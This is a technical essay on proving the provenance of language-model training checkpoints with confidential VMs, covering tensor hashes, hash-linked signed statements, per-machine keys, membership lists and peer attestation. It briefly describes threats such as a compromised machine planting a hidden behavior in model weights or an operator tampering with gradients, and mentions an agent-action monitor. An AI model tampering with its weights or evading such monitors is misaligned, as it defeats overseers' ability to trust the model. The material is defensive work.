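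tensor hash = SHA-256( name, number type, shape, content )

The program sorts the tensors by name and uses their hashes as the entries of a manifest or the leaves of a tree. As with report data, the encoding has to be unambiguous, so each hash has to cover the tensor's name, shape and number type as well as its content. The name matters because a language model has many layers with matrices of the same shape. If an operator swapped the matrices of layers 10 and 40, the list of content hashes would contain the same values, but the model would behave differently. The shape and number type matter because the same 24 bytes could be a 3-by-4 or 2-by-6 matrix of two-byte numbers, and there is more than one two-byte format.

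| Change after signing | Do file hashes still match? | Do tensor hashes still match? |
|---|---|---|
| Merge 64 shards into 7 files | no | yes |
| Load on 32 GPUs and save again | no | yes |
| Convert to another file format with the same values | no | yes |
| Delete separate optimizer files | yes, for the remaining files | yes, for the remaining tensors |
| Rename tensors, or join several into one | no | no |
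| Round the weights to 4 bits | no | no |

Rounding weights to fewer bits, called quantization, makes a model cheaper to run, so many people will download a version whose weights differ from the signed ones. An ordinary hash cannot match both versions. The developer can have measured code in a confidential VM do the rounding and sign a new statement containing the digests of both. Or, if the rounding is deterministic, anyone with the original weights can repeat it and compare the results.

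Sharding also splits individual tensors. Suppose a weight matrix has 8,192 rows and 28,672 columns, and the training software puts 128 rows on each of 64 GPUs, so no GPU has the whole matrix. The format can define fixed blocks of 128 rows and hash each block along with its position in the full matrix. If the developer later moves the job to 32 GPUs, each GPU holds two blocks instead of one, and the hashes don't change. If the new layout divides the matrix by columns, the software must reassemble the rows before hashing. The format also needs a rule for padding, the zeros that training software sometimes adds so that a tensor divides evenly. The simplest rule is to leave the padding out of the hash.

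Tensor hashes cover the numbers in a checkpoint but not the file around them. This is a security drawback because some older checkpoint formats can contain code that runs when the file is opened. An attacker could put malicious code in such a file alongside the correct tensors, and every tensor hash would still match. A downloader should therefore use a format that holds only data, or also check a signed file manifest. The developer can publish tensor hashes in the checkpoint statement and an OMS signature on the released files.

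### How long the hashing takes

Duddu and He timed a single SHA-256 hash over a model's weights in a TDX machine. It took 58 seconds for Ministral-8B, 59 for OLMo-2-7B and 65 for gemma-2-9b. If these models' weights take two bytes each, the speed was roughly a quarter of a gigabyte per second. This is slow for a modern server processor, so the measurement may include time spent loading the weights.

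At that speed, a flat hash of the 980 GB checkpoint would take about an hour. The example run saves a checkpoint every 15 to 30 minutes, so hashing would fall further behind with each save. But each GPU's shard is about as large as one of the models Duddu and He tested. If every machine hashes its eight shards in parallel, and its processor can sustain that speed on each one, hashing the checkpoint takes about a minute.

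Older Sigstore benchmarks show how much parallel hashing can speed up signing. On a machine with 48 virtual processors, an early version of the signing tool took 12.2 seconds to sign a 14 GB model, but 2.1 seconds when it split the files into 1 GB pieces and hashed them in parallel. On a machine with two virtual processors, both methods took about two minutes. Sigstore ran each test only once, and the times include signing as well as hashing.

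At the faster speed, one machine in the example would hash its 122.5 GB in about 18 seconds, or about one hour for all 200 checkpoints. That is 1 to 2% of the 50 to 100 hours of training, even if the GPUs wait each time. They don't have to wait if the VM has enough memory to keep a copy of the checkpoint while training continues. But the signing program must prevent changes to this copy until it has finished hashing, or the digest could cover a mixture of two steps.

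A faster hash function would also help. Sigstore's tool now supports BLAKE3, whose tree structure lets it use many processor cores on one file. Red Hat mentions GPU hashing as a possible later addition.

### Where the hashing has to happen

The signing program must hash the checkpoint in the VM's protected memory, before any of it reaches storage that the host controls. If the training software instead writes 64 files to a network disk and then runs an ordinary signing tool on the directory, the operator can replace the files between the two steps. The tool then computes a correct digest of the replacements, and the attested key signs weights from another run. The signature is still valid, and the attestation measurements are unchanged.

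A developer could introduce this flaw without noticing, because signing tools normally take a directory path. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* suggests building signing into the training framework, so that a call to `model.save()` also signs the model. This is safe here only if the function hashes the copy in memory and doesn't read the files back from disk.

The safe order is to copy a shard from the GPU into protected memory, hash it there, and then write the same bytes to storage. If the host alters the bytes afterwards, they no longer match the digest. The host can still destroy the files, so the developer needs backups, which can also be on untrusted storage.

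When a job resumes from a checkpoint, the VM must hash the files again before it uses them. It should read each chunk into protected memory, check that copy against the signed digest, and load the weights from the same copy. If it checked the file on disk and then opened it again, the host could swap the contents in between. Duddu and He follow this rule for inputs to their models. They hash the copy in protected memory, and they check data that doesn't fit there against its committed hash at each access.

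Chunk hashes are practical because the VM can check and load 64 MB at a time. With a flat hash, it would have to read all 980 GB before it could trust any of it. A matching digest shows that the checkpoint is genuine but not that it is the latest one, which matters when a job restarts.

### The checkpoint statement, field by field

A signed digest alone would tell a reader nothing about how the weights came about. Asvadishirehjini, Kantarcioglu and Malin (2020), in *GOAT*, offer an early example of a fuller message. In their system, an SGX enclave supervises training on an untrusted GPU by repeating randomly chosen steps. If the enclave finds no deviation, it signs

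SHA-256( SHA-256(weights) ‖ version number ‖ SHA-256(dataset) ‖ client's public key )

The message connects the final weights to a dataset and to the client who ordered the training. The training settings don't need to be in the message because the client chose them, but a third party couldn't learn them from it. The message doesn't identify the training code either. The enclave signs only the finished model. An implementation would have to fix the lengths of the version number and the key, for the same reason as in report data.

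In the example run, suppose the training software saves a checkpoint every 250 steps, so that the 200th comes at step 50,000. The statement for checkpoint 120 could have these ten fields:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Purpose | "checkpoint-statement" |
| Format version | 1 |
| Job identifier | "run-70b-01" |
| Sequence number | 120 |
| Step | 30,000 |
| Checkpoint digest | 32 bytes |
| Configuration hash | 32 bytes |
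| Code reference | 32 bytes |
| Data reference | 32 bytes |
| Hash of the previous statement | 32 bytes |

This statement is 219 bytes long in deterministic CBOR. An Ed25519 signature adds 64 bytes, so all 200 signed statements take up less than 60 KB.

The first two fields work as they do in the key description. The job identifier and configuration hash repeat values from that description, and a verifier compares them. The repetition is useful because developers sometimes change settings during a run, for example by lowering the learning rate after a problem. If the image allows such changes, each statement records the settings in force at that checkpoint. A verifier who sees the hash change can ask for the new configuration.

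If the configuration is secret, the program should add a random value, called a salt, to it before hashing. Otherwise an outsider could try likely combinations of settings until one produced the published hash. The developer can later reveal the salt to an auditor.

The code reference is a hash of the training program's source. The measurement M should already cover the program, but it covers the whole system image, which may contain separate programs for pretraining and fine-tuning. The code reference shows which one ran and gives a reviewer a specific set of files to read. The measured software has to compute this hash itself, because a value typed in by the operator would not prove which program ran.

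The data reference needs more thought. GOAT's dataset hash identifies the data that the client supplied, but a training program could read only half of a dataset, or read some parts many times. The signing program can instead keep a running hash of the batches, the small groups of examples that the model trains on at each step:

b(0) = hash of the dataset's manifest

b(i) = SHA-256( b(i−1) ‖ SHA-256(batch i) )

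The statement for checkpoint 120 contains b(30,000), which depends on every batch so far and their order. An auditor with the data and the batch order can recompute it. This adds little work, because a batch of text is tiny compared with the model.

The example has no date field, because a guest often gets the time from the host. If the date matters, an outside party has to record it, as with AWS's attestation documents.

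The developer can use an existing file format. According to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1*, the signing tool already writes its manifest as an in-toto statement, a general format for claims about software. The statement's subject identifies the files, and its predicate contains the claim. *OMS model signature and other attestations*, by ralphbean, explains that model signatures, build records and lists of components can all use this structure with different predicates. The checkpoint digest could therefore be the subject, and the other fields could go in the predicate. Sigstore describes trusted provenance for machine learning as a future step, so the developer would still have to define those fields.

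### What the links expose

Each statement contains the SHA-256 hash of the whole signed statement before it. Statement 1 has none before it, so it can contain the hash of the key description instead, which ties the start of the chain to the attestation report. The signing program keeps the latest hash in protected memory, and the operator can't make it leave a statement out of the chain.

Suppose the run went wrong at checkpoint 73 and the developer withholds that checkpoint's statement. The sequence numbers then jump from 72 to 74. The developer can't renumber the rest without invalidating the signatures, and statement 74 contains a hash that matches nothing in the published set. The hashes also fail to match if the developer publishes statements 73 and 74 in the wrong order or inserts one from another run. The developer can still delete the checkpoint files. The statement would then show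 that the checkpoint existed and what its digest was, but not its contents.

A verifier can't tell from the links alone that a chain stops early. If the developer publishes statements 1 to 180 and hides the last 20, all 180 are still correctly linked. The configuration gives the planned number of steps, so a verifier would expect the last statement to be at step 50,000. The signing program could also mark the last statement as final.

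Forks are the hardest case. An operator might load checkpoint 100 into two VMs and train two different models from it. Each VM produces a statement 101 that contains the hash of statement 100, and each chain is valid on its own. Anyone who sees both chains can prove the fork by showing two signed statements with the same job identifier and sequence number, but a person who sees only one chain has no reason to suspect a fork. The developer therefore has to publish the statements where everyone sees the same list, such as in a public log.

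Vaswani, Volos and colleagues (2022), in *Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs*, used counters instead of links. Graphcore's IPU is an AI chip with 1,472 small cores, called tiles, and this version had experimental security hardware. At each save, every tile writes its part of the model in encrypted frames of at most 1 KB. A 16-byte value at the start of each frame encodes the following:

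- an epoch counter, which goes up each time the job resumes
- a checkpoint number, which goes up at each save
- the chip and tile that wrote the frame
- the frame's position

When the job loads a checkpoint, each tile calculates the value it expects and raises an error if a frame has a different one. The host therefore can't swap parts between tiles or mix frames from two checkpoints. The attestation report also contains the epoch and checkpoint number the job starts from. The people who supply the training data can check these before releasing their decryption keys.

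The design suited its purpose of letting several parties train together on a machine that none of them trusted, but it wouldn't be enough for a published checkpoint. Checking the frames requires the secret encryption key, and anyone with that key could also forge them. With a signature, anyone can check the checkpoint using a public key that can't be used to forge it. The counters also order checkpoints without tying each one to the contents of earlier ones. Vaswani and colleagues did not guarantee that a job resumes from its latest checkpoint, because this would need trusted storage. Their prototype used one chip and did not yet implement secure resumption.

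### Committing to every update

The example's statements are 250 training steps apart, and hash links can't show what happened in between. Statement 74 proves that the signing program signed it after statement 73. The measured training code is the only basis for concluding that the weights in checkpoint 74 came from 250 honest steps on those in checkpoint 73.

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, describe a system that records every step. Hashing the full state each time would be far too slow. The example's steps last between 3.6 and 7.2 seconds, and even the fast estimate for hashing was 18. Their system instead computes a sketch, a much smaller summary of the weights. It multiplies each weight matrix θ by a fixed matrix Q that has fewer columns, and hashes the product:

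sketch = Hash( θQ )

A change to a few weights almost certainly changes the product. A cheater could look for a change that leaves the product the same, but it would have to alter many weights at once, which makes it easier to catch by other means. Liu and Sharma optimized changes to fool the sketch on a model with 100 million parameters, and the sketch detected the changes they tested.

For each update, the system records a sketch of the weights before and after, a hash of the optimizer state before and after, and hashes of the batch. The records form a chain:

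record(i) = ( contents, hash of record(i−1), next public key, signature )

Each signing key signs one record and then expires. The chain links the model's contents as well as the messages, because the sketch of the weights after one update must equal the sketch before the next. An operator who swaps in other weights between two steps would have to find weights with the same sketch.

The system also repeats about 1% of the updates to check that they follow the declared training procedure. It chooses them using a hash of the finished record, so the trainer can't know in advance which ones will be checked. This check would usually miss a single forged update, but it would almost certainly detect an attack that needs hundreds of them. At each checkpoint, the system adds a hash of the complete weights, and a verifier recomputes both this hash and the sketch from the downloaded file.

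Besides a running hash, the batch records include a separate hash for every short window of text, so a verifier can check whether a particular passage was in the training data, such as a question from a test the model later did well on. For a 2-billion-parameter model on two GPUs, the whole system slowed each step by at most 19% and used at most 11% more memory.

Liu and Sharma's security proofs assume a zkVM, a system that produces a mathematical proof that a program ran correctly. Their practical version is faster and guards the keys with a deliberately obscured program, assuming that the trainer can't copy or imitate it. That is a strong assumption when the developer has full control of the machine and months to study the program. Neither approach uses protected hardware, but a confidential VM could run the same recording software and protect its keys in hardware. An auditor would then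 have evidence about the individual steps, as well as the source code behind M. Liu and Sharma have not tested their system on models larger than 2 billion parameters, so its overhead for a 70-billion-parameter run is unknown.

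## How do many machines sign one checkpoint?

An attestation report describes one confidential VM on one machine, so the 64-GPU example produces eight reports. They don't prove that the eight machines trained together. All eight contain the same measurement M, but so would a report from any other VM started from the published image. The key descriptions all give the job as "run-70b-01", but the operator could start a ninth VM, or a second set of eight, under the same name. A verifier therefore needs a rule for deciding which machines belong to the run.

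The developer can give each machine its own key, have a coordinator sign for all of them, or share one key among them. These designs differ most in what an attacker can forge after taking over a single machine.

### A key for each machine

With individual keys, each machine signs for the part of the checkpoint it holds:

1. At launch, each VM creates its own signing key and gets a report for it.
2. At each save, each VM hashes its own 122.5 GB in protected memory.
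3. It signs a statement containing this shard digest, its machine number, and the job, step and sequence number.
4. The verifier checks eight reports and eight signatures, confirms that the statements agree on the job and step, and combines the shard digests into the checkpoint digest.

The verifier has to match each signature to the right report. Phala's *Attestation* gives the same instruction for its AI gateway, which can run as several instances behind one address.

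If the operator forks the job, two sets of machines could reach the same step with different weights, and the operator could then mix their shards. To prevent this, the machines can exchange shard digests before signing. Each machine then computes the digest of the whole checkpoint and signs the same complete statement.

An attacker who takes over one machine can sign a false digest only for that machine's eighth of the checkpoint. An eighth of this model is 8.75 billion parameters, which may be enough to plant a hidden behavior. The other machines could detect a swap in the weights, because in this kind of training each machine regularly receives the others' weights for its own calculations. To check for a swap, every machine would hash all 140 GB of two-byte weights, which would take about 20 seconds per save at the faster speed estimated earlier. This check wouldn't cover the optimizer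 state, because no other machine receives it.

The attacker could do more damage during training by sending false gradients at every step. The other seven machines would apply those gradients to their own shards and correctly sign the results. Giving each machine its own key limits which files one machine can forge, but doesn't limit how much that machine can influence the model.

### A coordinator that signs for all

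A run on 2,000 machines would leave every verifier with 2,000 reports to check. A coordinator, a small program in its own confidential VM, can check them once:

1. Each training machine sends the coordinator a report that commits to the machine's own key.
2. The coordinator compares the report with a list of permitted measurements and admits the machine if it matches.
3. At each save, the machines send their signed shard digests.
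4. The coordinator computes the checkpoint digest and signs one statement with its own attested key.

The verifier then needs one report, one signature, and the coordinator's source code and list. Edgeless Systems' *The Contrast Coordinator* describes such a coordinator for containers in general. Its list is a file called the manifest, which together with the coordinator's report serves as one attestation statement for the whole deployment.

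Contrast's manifest lists permitted software, not individual machines, so a new machine can join if its software matches. This is useful for a web service that adds and removes machines, but a training coordinator should admit exactly eight keys.

A compromised training machine can falsify only its own shard digest, but a compromised coordinator can sign any checkpoint. A bug in the coordinator's checks could be almost as serious. IOActive's *Microsoft Signing Transparency Service Security Assessment* (2025) reports a coding error that could have prevented the service from validating attestation data correctly. Microsoft fixed the error, and IOActive otherwise judged the service robust. A developer should publish the machines' attestation reports and signed digests with the coordinator's statement, so that others can repeat the coordinator's checks.

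Contrast's recovery procedure would also be a problem in a training run. Contrast signs its history of manifests with a key derived from a secret seed. To restart the coordinator, a person called the seed share owner decrypts the seed outside the VM and sends it in. If the developer had this role, it could derive the key and sign a false history.

### One shared key

If every machine holds the same private key, any of them can sign for the whole run. Howard, Alder and colleagues (2023), in *Confidential Consortium Framework*, describe a system with a shared key. CCF, as they call it, runs applications for several organizations in Intel SGX enclaves and isn't for model training. Each machine, or node, has its own key that it never shares. All the nodes also hold the private key of the service, which they keep only in enclave memory. A new node gets it as follows:

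1. The node creates its own key pair and obtains a quote. In a Microsoft ledger service that uses CCF, the quote contains a hash of the node's public key, according to Microsoft's *Establish trust on Azure confidential ledger*.
2. The service checks the quote and looks up the measurement in its list of permitted code.
3. If both checks succeed, the new node receives the service's private key.

This design tolerates failures well, because the key survives as long as one machine does, and users see the same public key throughout. But an attacker who extracts the key from any machine can sign any checkpoint for the run, on any computer, and the signature won't show which machine leaked the key. Removing that machine doesn't stop the attacker, who still has the key.

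A service can also give each machine a different key. The system in *Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack* (2026) derives separate storage keys for each node and releases them only after the node and the key service have attested to each other. If signing keys were derived this way, a leak from one machine would expose only that machine's key, but the key service could still compute all of them.

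With eight machines, giving each its own key is the safest choice. An attacker would need all eight keys to forge a complete checkpoint, and checking eight attestation reports takes little work.

### The membership list

With individual keys, a verifier has to know which eight to expect. The machines can settle this at the start of the run by signing a membership list:

| Field | Value in the example |
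|---|---|
| Purpose | "membership-list" |
| Job identifier | "run-70b-01" |
| List version | 1 |
| First checkpoint covered | 1 |
| Hash of the previous list | none |
| Members | 8 entries, each with a machine number, a 32-byte public key and a 32-byte hash of the machine's attestation report |

Each VM checks the other seven reports, confirms that its own key is in the list, and signs the list. The list takes up about 600 bytes. Every checkpoint statement then includes the list's hash as an extra field, which lengthens the statement from 219 to 254 bytes. The report hashes prevent the operator from later substituting different evidence for the same key.

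The verifier still has to check every report. If the job configuration specifies eight machines, the verifier should reject a list of seven or nine reports. It should also confirm that the reports come from different chips. Each AMD chip signs with its own key, so eight reports forged with one stolen key would all trace back to the same chip.

Existing systems also tie machines to a group. Constellation, another product from Edgeless Systems, adds a cluster's ID to a VM's runtime measurements when the VM is first set up, which ties all its later attestations to that cluster. Fortanix identifies each machine that joins its DSM cluster by a hash of a hardware identifier from the machine's attestation report. It can also require several administrators to approve a new machine. In a training run, a similar approval step could give an outside auditor a say in which machines join.

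### Replacing a machine

Suppose machine 5 fails at step 30,100, which is 100 steps after checkpoint 120. The other seven VMs are still running, so they still have their keys.

1. The operator starts machine 9 from the same image. It creates its own key and requests a report that commits to the key, the job identifier and a nonce made from random values that the seven survivors supply.
2. Each survivor checks the report.
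3. The survivors and machine 9 sign version 2 of the membership list, which has machine 9's entry in place of machine 5's. It contains the hash of version 1 and applies from checkpoint 121.
4. Machine 9 loads machine 5's part of checkpoint 120 from storage and checks it against the signed digest. The survivors return to the same checkpoint.
5. The machines repeat the 100 lost steps, which takes 6 to 12 minutes, and train on to step 30,250. All eight then sign statement 121.

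A verifier uses version 1 of the list for statements 1 to 120 and version 2 after that, and checks nine reports in all.

The developer must decide in advance how many of the old members have to sign a change to the membership list. If there are eight machines and the rule requires seven signatures, two simultaneous failures end the run. CCF requires a majority of both the old and the new membership. A majority of eight is five, so under this rule the run could continue after three simultaneous failures. The rule applies only to membership changes, and all eight current members still have to sign each checkpoint.

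Machine 5 may not have failed. The operator could have disconnected it while its VM kept running with the key in memory. With individual keys this does little harm, because machine 5 can't sign for the other seven, and version 2 excludes its key from checkpoint 121 onward. With a shared key, the disconnected machine could still sign for the whole run, so the others would have to create a new key every time a machine left.

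If machine 5 comes back, it should join with a new key. Howard and colleagues follow this rule because the files on a crashed node's disk may be out of date.

Sometimes the replacement needs different software, for example after a security fix, and so has a different measurement. In CCF, the organizations that govern the service vote on which code may join, and by default a strict majority must agree. If the developer, the hosting company and an auditor each had one vote, the developer couldn't introduce a new image alone.

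The developer should publish every version of the list. Contrast keeps a similar hash-linked history of its manifests, but stores it in the cluster, where removing the coordinator also removes the history.

### Combining the signatures

Eight Ed25519 signatures take up 512 bytes per checkpoint, or about 102 KB for all 200. Two cryptographic methods can replace them with a single short signature:

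| | List of Ed25519 signatures | BLS aggregate | FROST, any 5 of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature data per checkpoint | 512 bytes | 96 bytes | 64 bytes |
| Public keys needed | 8, totaling 256 bytes | 8, totaling 384 bytes | 1, of 32 bytes |
| Machines that must sign | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Shows which machines signed | yes | yes | no |

BLS is a signature scheme in which anyone can add several signatures together. Boneh, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *BLS Signatures*, define it in a draft standard, which Boneh and colleagues revised in July 2026. Each machine has a secret number s(i) and a public key K(i) = s(i) · P, where P is a fixed point on an elliptic curve. To sign a statement, the machine hashes it to a curve point Q and computes s(i) · Q. If all eight sign the same statement, then

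sum of signatures = ( s(1) + … + s(8) ) · Q

sum of public keys = ( s(1) + … + s(8) ) · P

and the verifier can check the first sum against the second as if they were a single signature and key.

A dishonest machine can exploit this addition. Machine 8 could wait until it has seen the other keys, choose a secret number x, and announce

K(8) = x · P − K(1) − … − K(7)

The eight keys now add up to x · P, so machine 8 can sign for all eight machines by itself. Requiring each machine to prove that it knows the secret number for its key prevents this rogue key attack, because machine 8 doesn't know the number for K(8). This proof of possession adds little for a single attested key.

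For the example job, BLS would save 416 bytes per checkpoint, or about 83 KB over a run that stores 196 TB. It wouldn't save time either. According to the draft, verifying one BLS signature takes 2.7 milliseconds on a typical laptop, compared with 0.079 for ECDSA, another common scheme, so eight ECDSA checks would take less than a quarter as long as one BLS check. BLS would save more space with 2,000 machines, whose Ed25519 signatures would take up 128 KB per checkpoint.

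In a threshold scheme, the machines hold shares of one private key, and a chosen number of them can sign together. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) specifies such a scheme. The private key s is the value of a secret polynomial at 0, and machine i holds s(i), the polynomial's value at i. For any five machines to be able to sign, the polynomial must have degree four, because five points determine it and four reveal nothing about s.

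Signing takes two rounds. The machines first publish commitments to fresh random numbers. Then each of the five signers computes

z(i) = r(i) + λ(i) · s(i) · c

where r(i) comes from its random numbers, c is a hash that covers the message, and λ(i) is a public weight chosen so that the five values λ(i) · s(i) add up to s. The sum of the five results is therefore r + s · c, where r is the sum of the r(i). This has the same form as an ordinary Ed25519 signature, so existing software can verify it, and no machine ever has to assemble s.

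The example run shouldn't use a five-machine threshold for checkpoints, because each machine holds a different part of the state. Five machines could approve a checkpoint without signatures from the other three, which hold 367.5 GB of it. If one machine didn't sign because the digest didn't match its shard, the others could still approve the checkpoint.

A threshold of eight would require every machine to sign, but losing one would make the key permanently unusable, since the other seven couldn't sign or issue a new share. With a lower threshold, the remaining machines can issue new shares when the membership changes. *Towards Decentralized Trust and Governance for SSI-Compliant EUDI Wallets* (2026) describes a key service for digital identity wallets that redistributes shares only among nodes whose measurements satisfy its policy. FROST doesn't specify how the machines initially get their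 shares. Connolly and colleagues describe a trusted dealer as one option, but the dealer would know the whole key.

### Checking the other machines before exchanging gradients

The machines send one another gradients at every step, over a network that the operator controls. If they don't authenticate this traffic, the operator can alter the gradients in transit and so manipulate the model without touching any VM. Every machine would still run the expected code and correctly hash and sign its shard, so the verifier would find eight valid reports and eight valid signatures. Encryption alone isn't enough, because some forms of it let an attacker change a message without reading it. The machines also need to detect old messages, or the operator could replay the gradients from an earlier step.

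So each machine has to attest its peers before training. It needs to know which measurement, M, to expect, but a developer can't write M into the image, because that would change M. *Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem* (Imamura, 2026) describes the same problem for two different images, such as a trainer and a coordinator. If image A contains B's measurement and image B contains A's, updating either image makes the measurement in the other out of date, and each correction requires another.

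When all the machines run the same image, as in the example, each can compare its peers' measurements with the one in its own report. A match shows only that they run the same software, so the outside verifier still has to check that M is the right value. A shared image also has to contain the code for every role.

When machines run different images, Imamura builds programs that can reconstruct each other's source code. One machine can then rebuild the other's image and compute its measurement. In a test with two very simple AWS Nitro Enclaves, this took just under seven seconds. A training image with GPU drivers and libraries would take longer.

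Imamura also describes a two-way check that could work between any two training machines, A and B:

1. A and B exchange nonces and temporary public keys, and compute a shared secret from them.
2. B requests a report whose report data is a hash of A's nonce, both temporary public keys and a value derived from the shared secret.
3. A checks the report, recomputes the hash and compares the measurement.
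4. B checks A in the same way. After that, they encrypt and authenticate their messages with another key derived from the shared secret.

As in the protocol from Weinhold and colleagues, the shared secret prevents a relay attack. With eight machines there are 28 pairs, and each machine produces seven reports, one for each of the others. Weinhold and colleagues measured 6 milliseconds per report, so seven reports take 42 milliseconds.

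NVFlare's *Confidential Computing* describes similar checks in NVIDIA's software for federated training. The server and clients check each other when a client registers, exchange new evidence at regular intervals, and shut the system down if a site fails a check. But NVFlare doesn't check sites that don't use confidential computing. A training run with signed checkpoints can't allow this exception, because the operator of an unprotected machine could send any gradients they liked.

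Some systems repeat the check on a fixed schedule. In the network described in *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026), each VM attests again about every 72 minutes, which would mean 42 to 83 times during the example run. Repeating the check helps detect a machine that no longer meets the requirements, but it may not detect an attacker who took over a VM after launch, because the takeover doesn't change M.

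After the initial check, machines can authenticate their connections with certificates from a certificate service. In c8s, a platform that Confidential AI offers for training among other uses, such a service checks each machine's evidence and issues it a certificate. Machines reject almost all incoming traffic that doesn't use these certificates. Edgeless Systems' *Service mesh* describes a similar arrangement in Contrast, but Contrast lets the developer switch off authentication for individual ports, so someone reviewing a training image would have to check for such exceptions.

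Both products authenticate TCP connections, the usual kind on the internet. Large training clusters often use RDMA instead, which writes data directly into another machine's memory, so the training software may have to authenticate the gradients itself. In the example, each machine updates an eighth of the weights and needs the other seven machines' gradients for that part. At two bytes per gradient, it receives 122.5 GB per step, even after each machine has summed its own GPUs' gradients. With steps of 3.6 to 7.2 seconds, each machine would have to authenticate 17 to 34 GB per second.

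### A signed record of every exchange

Guo, Vaswani and colleagues (2024) argue in *VerifiableFL* that authenticated connections are too weak as evidence, because an attacker who extracts a connection's key through a side channel can forge messages on it. Their system is for federated learning among several organizations, any of which may cheat.

VerifiableFL splits the work into tasks, such as training, adding privacy noise and combining updates, and runs each in a separate protected environment. After every task, the hardware signs a record:

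record = ( hashes of inputs, measurement of the code, hashes of outputs )

An auditor connects two records when an output hash in one matches an input hash in the other. If someone altered an update on its way between two organizations, the hashes don't match and the auditor can't connect the records. If an organization skipped the privacy step, all the hashes may still match, but the chain of records lacks a step the auditor expects. Each organization also signs its records with a long-term key, so the auditor can tell who is responsible for a problem.

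The protected environments hold no secrets in this design. Only the hardware's attestation key signs records, so reading the VM's memory doesn't help an attacker forge one. Guo and colleagues couldn't change AMD's firmware, so their prototype falls short of this design. It signs records with a virtual TPM in a more privileged part of the same VM.

They tested the system with four organizations over ten rounds of training. For language models, each organization had one H100 GPU:

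| Model | Slowdown compared with unprotected training |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 (137 million parameters) | less than 10% |
| DistilGPT2 | 7% |
| BERT | 9% |
| VGG9 | 9% |
| LeNet | 29% |

LeNet is so small that the fixed overhead of each exchange made up a large share of the total. For GPT-2, running the same training in ordinary confidential VMs, without the records, had an overhead of up to 4%. The signatures added very little, since AMD's hardware produced a report in less than 7 milliseconds. Hashing took much longer, at 686 milliseconds per gigabyte on a small VM.

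At that speed, a machine in the 64-GPU example would need about 84 seconds to hash the gradients it receives in one step, though the step lasts at most 7.2 seconds. Faster processors would narrow the gap, but hashing would still take 18 seconds at the more optimistic speed. Such records are more practical when machines exchange data less often, for example when several data centers train separately and combine their weights every few hundred steps.

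## Should the key be attested once, or each checkpoint separately?

In the designs described so far, each machine gets an attestation report for its key at launch and then signs all 200 checkpoint statements with that key. The machine could instead request a new report at every save and put a hash of the checkpoint statement in it:

| Design | Report data | Key that signs the checkpoint statement |
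|---|---|---|
| Key attested once | SHA-512( key description ) | the attested signing key in the VM |
| Each checkpoint attested | SHA-512( checkpoint statement ) | the vendor attestation key in the chip |

In the second design, the VM needs no signing key. The federated learning system VerifiableFL uses this design. The examples of the two designs below come from areas other than training.

### One attestation, many signatures

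Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026), in *KNOX*, describe a sandbox that lets regulators check how an AI agent behaves before a company releases it. It runs on a TDX machine with an H100 GPU. A monitor inside the VM compares each action the agent proposes, such as sending an email, with a policy, and blocks any action the policy doesn't allow. The monitor records actions and verdicts in a hash-linked log:

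c(i) = H( c(i−1) ‖ i ‖ hash of record i )

The last value, c(N), commits to the contents and order of all N records. A second hash, s, commits to the log's structure, which matters when several agents work in parallel.

KNOX creates a signing key in the VM's memory at startup. The hardware attests the key once, and the monitor then signs its records in memory instead of calling the hardware each time.

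The paper gives conflicting accounts of what goes into report data. The passage on this optimization puts the public key there, while the verification procedure tells the verifier to look there for c(N) and s. A definition in the appendix combines the two:

report data = H( c(N), s, pk )

The evaluation matches this combined version, since Duddu and colleagues timed one hardware attestation and one in-memory signature for each log:

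| Work | Time per log |
|---|---|
| Hardware attestation | 3.2–4.7 ms |
| Signature in memory | about 0.1 ms |
| Hashing the records | 2.6–9.1 ms |
| Building the log and checking actions, without the AI judge | 11–40 ms |

All of this together took less than 1% as long as the agents' work. Hardware attestation took 30 to 50 times as long as signing, but building the log took longer than either.

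KNOX can request the report only when the log is complete, because the report covers c(N). If the run crashes first, a verifier can accept the log only as an unfinished record. This is a small loss for tasks that take a few minutes at most. But a training job that followed the same order could crash at checkpoint 199 and leave 199 statements signed with a key that nobody can trace to hardware. This is another reason to get the report for the key before the first training step.

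### No signing key in the VM

Kettle, the build system, puts a hash of its build record in report data, so the hardware's signature on the report is also the signature on the record. Arko and Asad write, "There is no in-guest signing key." They present this as a way to meet the third level of SLSA, an industry standard for software supply chains. That level requires that build scripts have no access to signing keys. Kettle can create a key for an encrypted connection when a customer wants to send secret source code, but that key is not used to sign the build record.

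This arrangement suits Kettle because each build runs in a new VM and produces one record. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use a similar one to test AI models for safety. The developer doesn't want to show the auditor the model's weights, and the auditor doesn't want to show the developer the test questions. Their system works as follows:

1. An AWS Nitro Enclave creates a key pair and gets an attestation document for the public key.
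2. The developer and the auditor check the document and use the public key to send the model and the test in encrypted form.
3. The enclave runs the test and hashes the model, the test code and the test data.
4. The enclave requests a second attestation document containing those hashes and publishes it in a public log with the result.

The key pair protects only the uploads. The enclave doesn't need to sign the second document, because the hashes go directly into the hardware-backed evidence. The enclave can also round a model's weights to fewer bits and attest the hashes of both versions in the same way.

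The audit pseudocode contains a mistake that a checkpoint signer could easily repeat. Schnabl and colleagues describe the second document as tying the model and the test to the result, but their pseudocode passes only the hashes of the model and the test to the attestation function. Someone who implemented it literally could publish any score next to a genuine document. In a checkpoint design, the hash in report data must cover the whole statement. If it covered only the checkpoint digest, the operator could change the step number or configuration afterwards.

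Removing the signing key doesn't stop malicious code in the VM from getting a false statement signed. A build script with access to the reporting interface could get the hardware to sign a false build record. Arko and Asad plan to run builds in an inner sandbox, but Kettle doesn't have one yet. A training VM needs to restrict access to the reporting interface in either design.

### What 200 attestations cost

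Duddu and He timed both designs in their system for running models on private data. When several people asked questions about one document, a hardware quote for each signed item added 0.07 to 0.13% to the running time. Signing with a key attested once added 0.003 to 0.005%, about 24 times less, though few operators would notice either slowdown.

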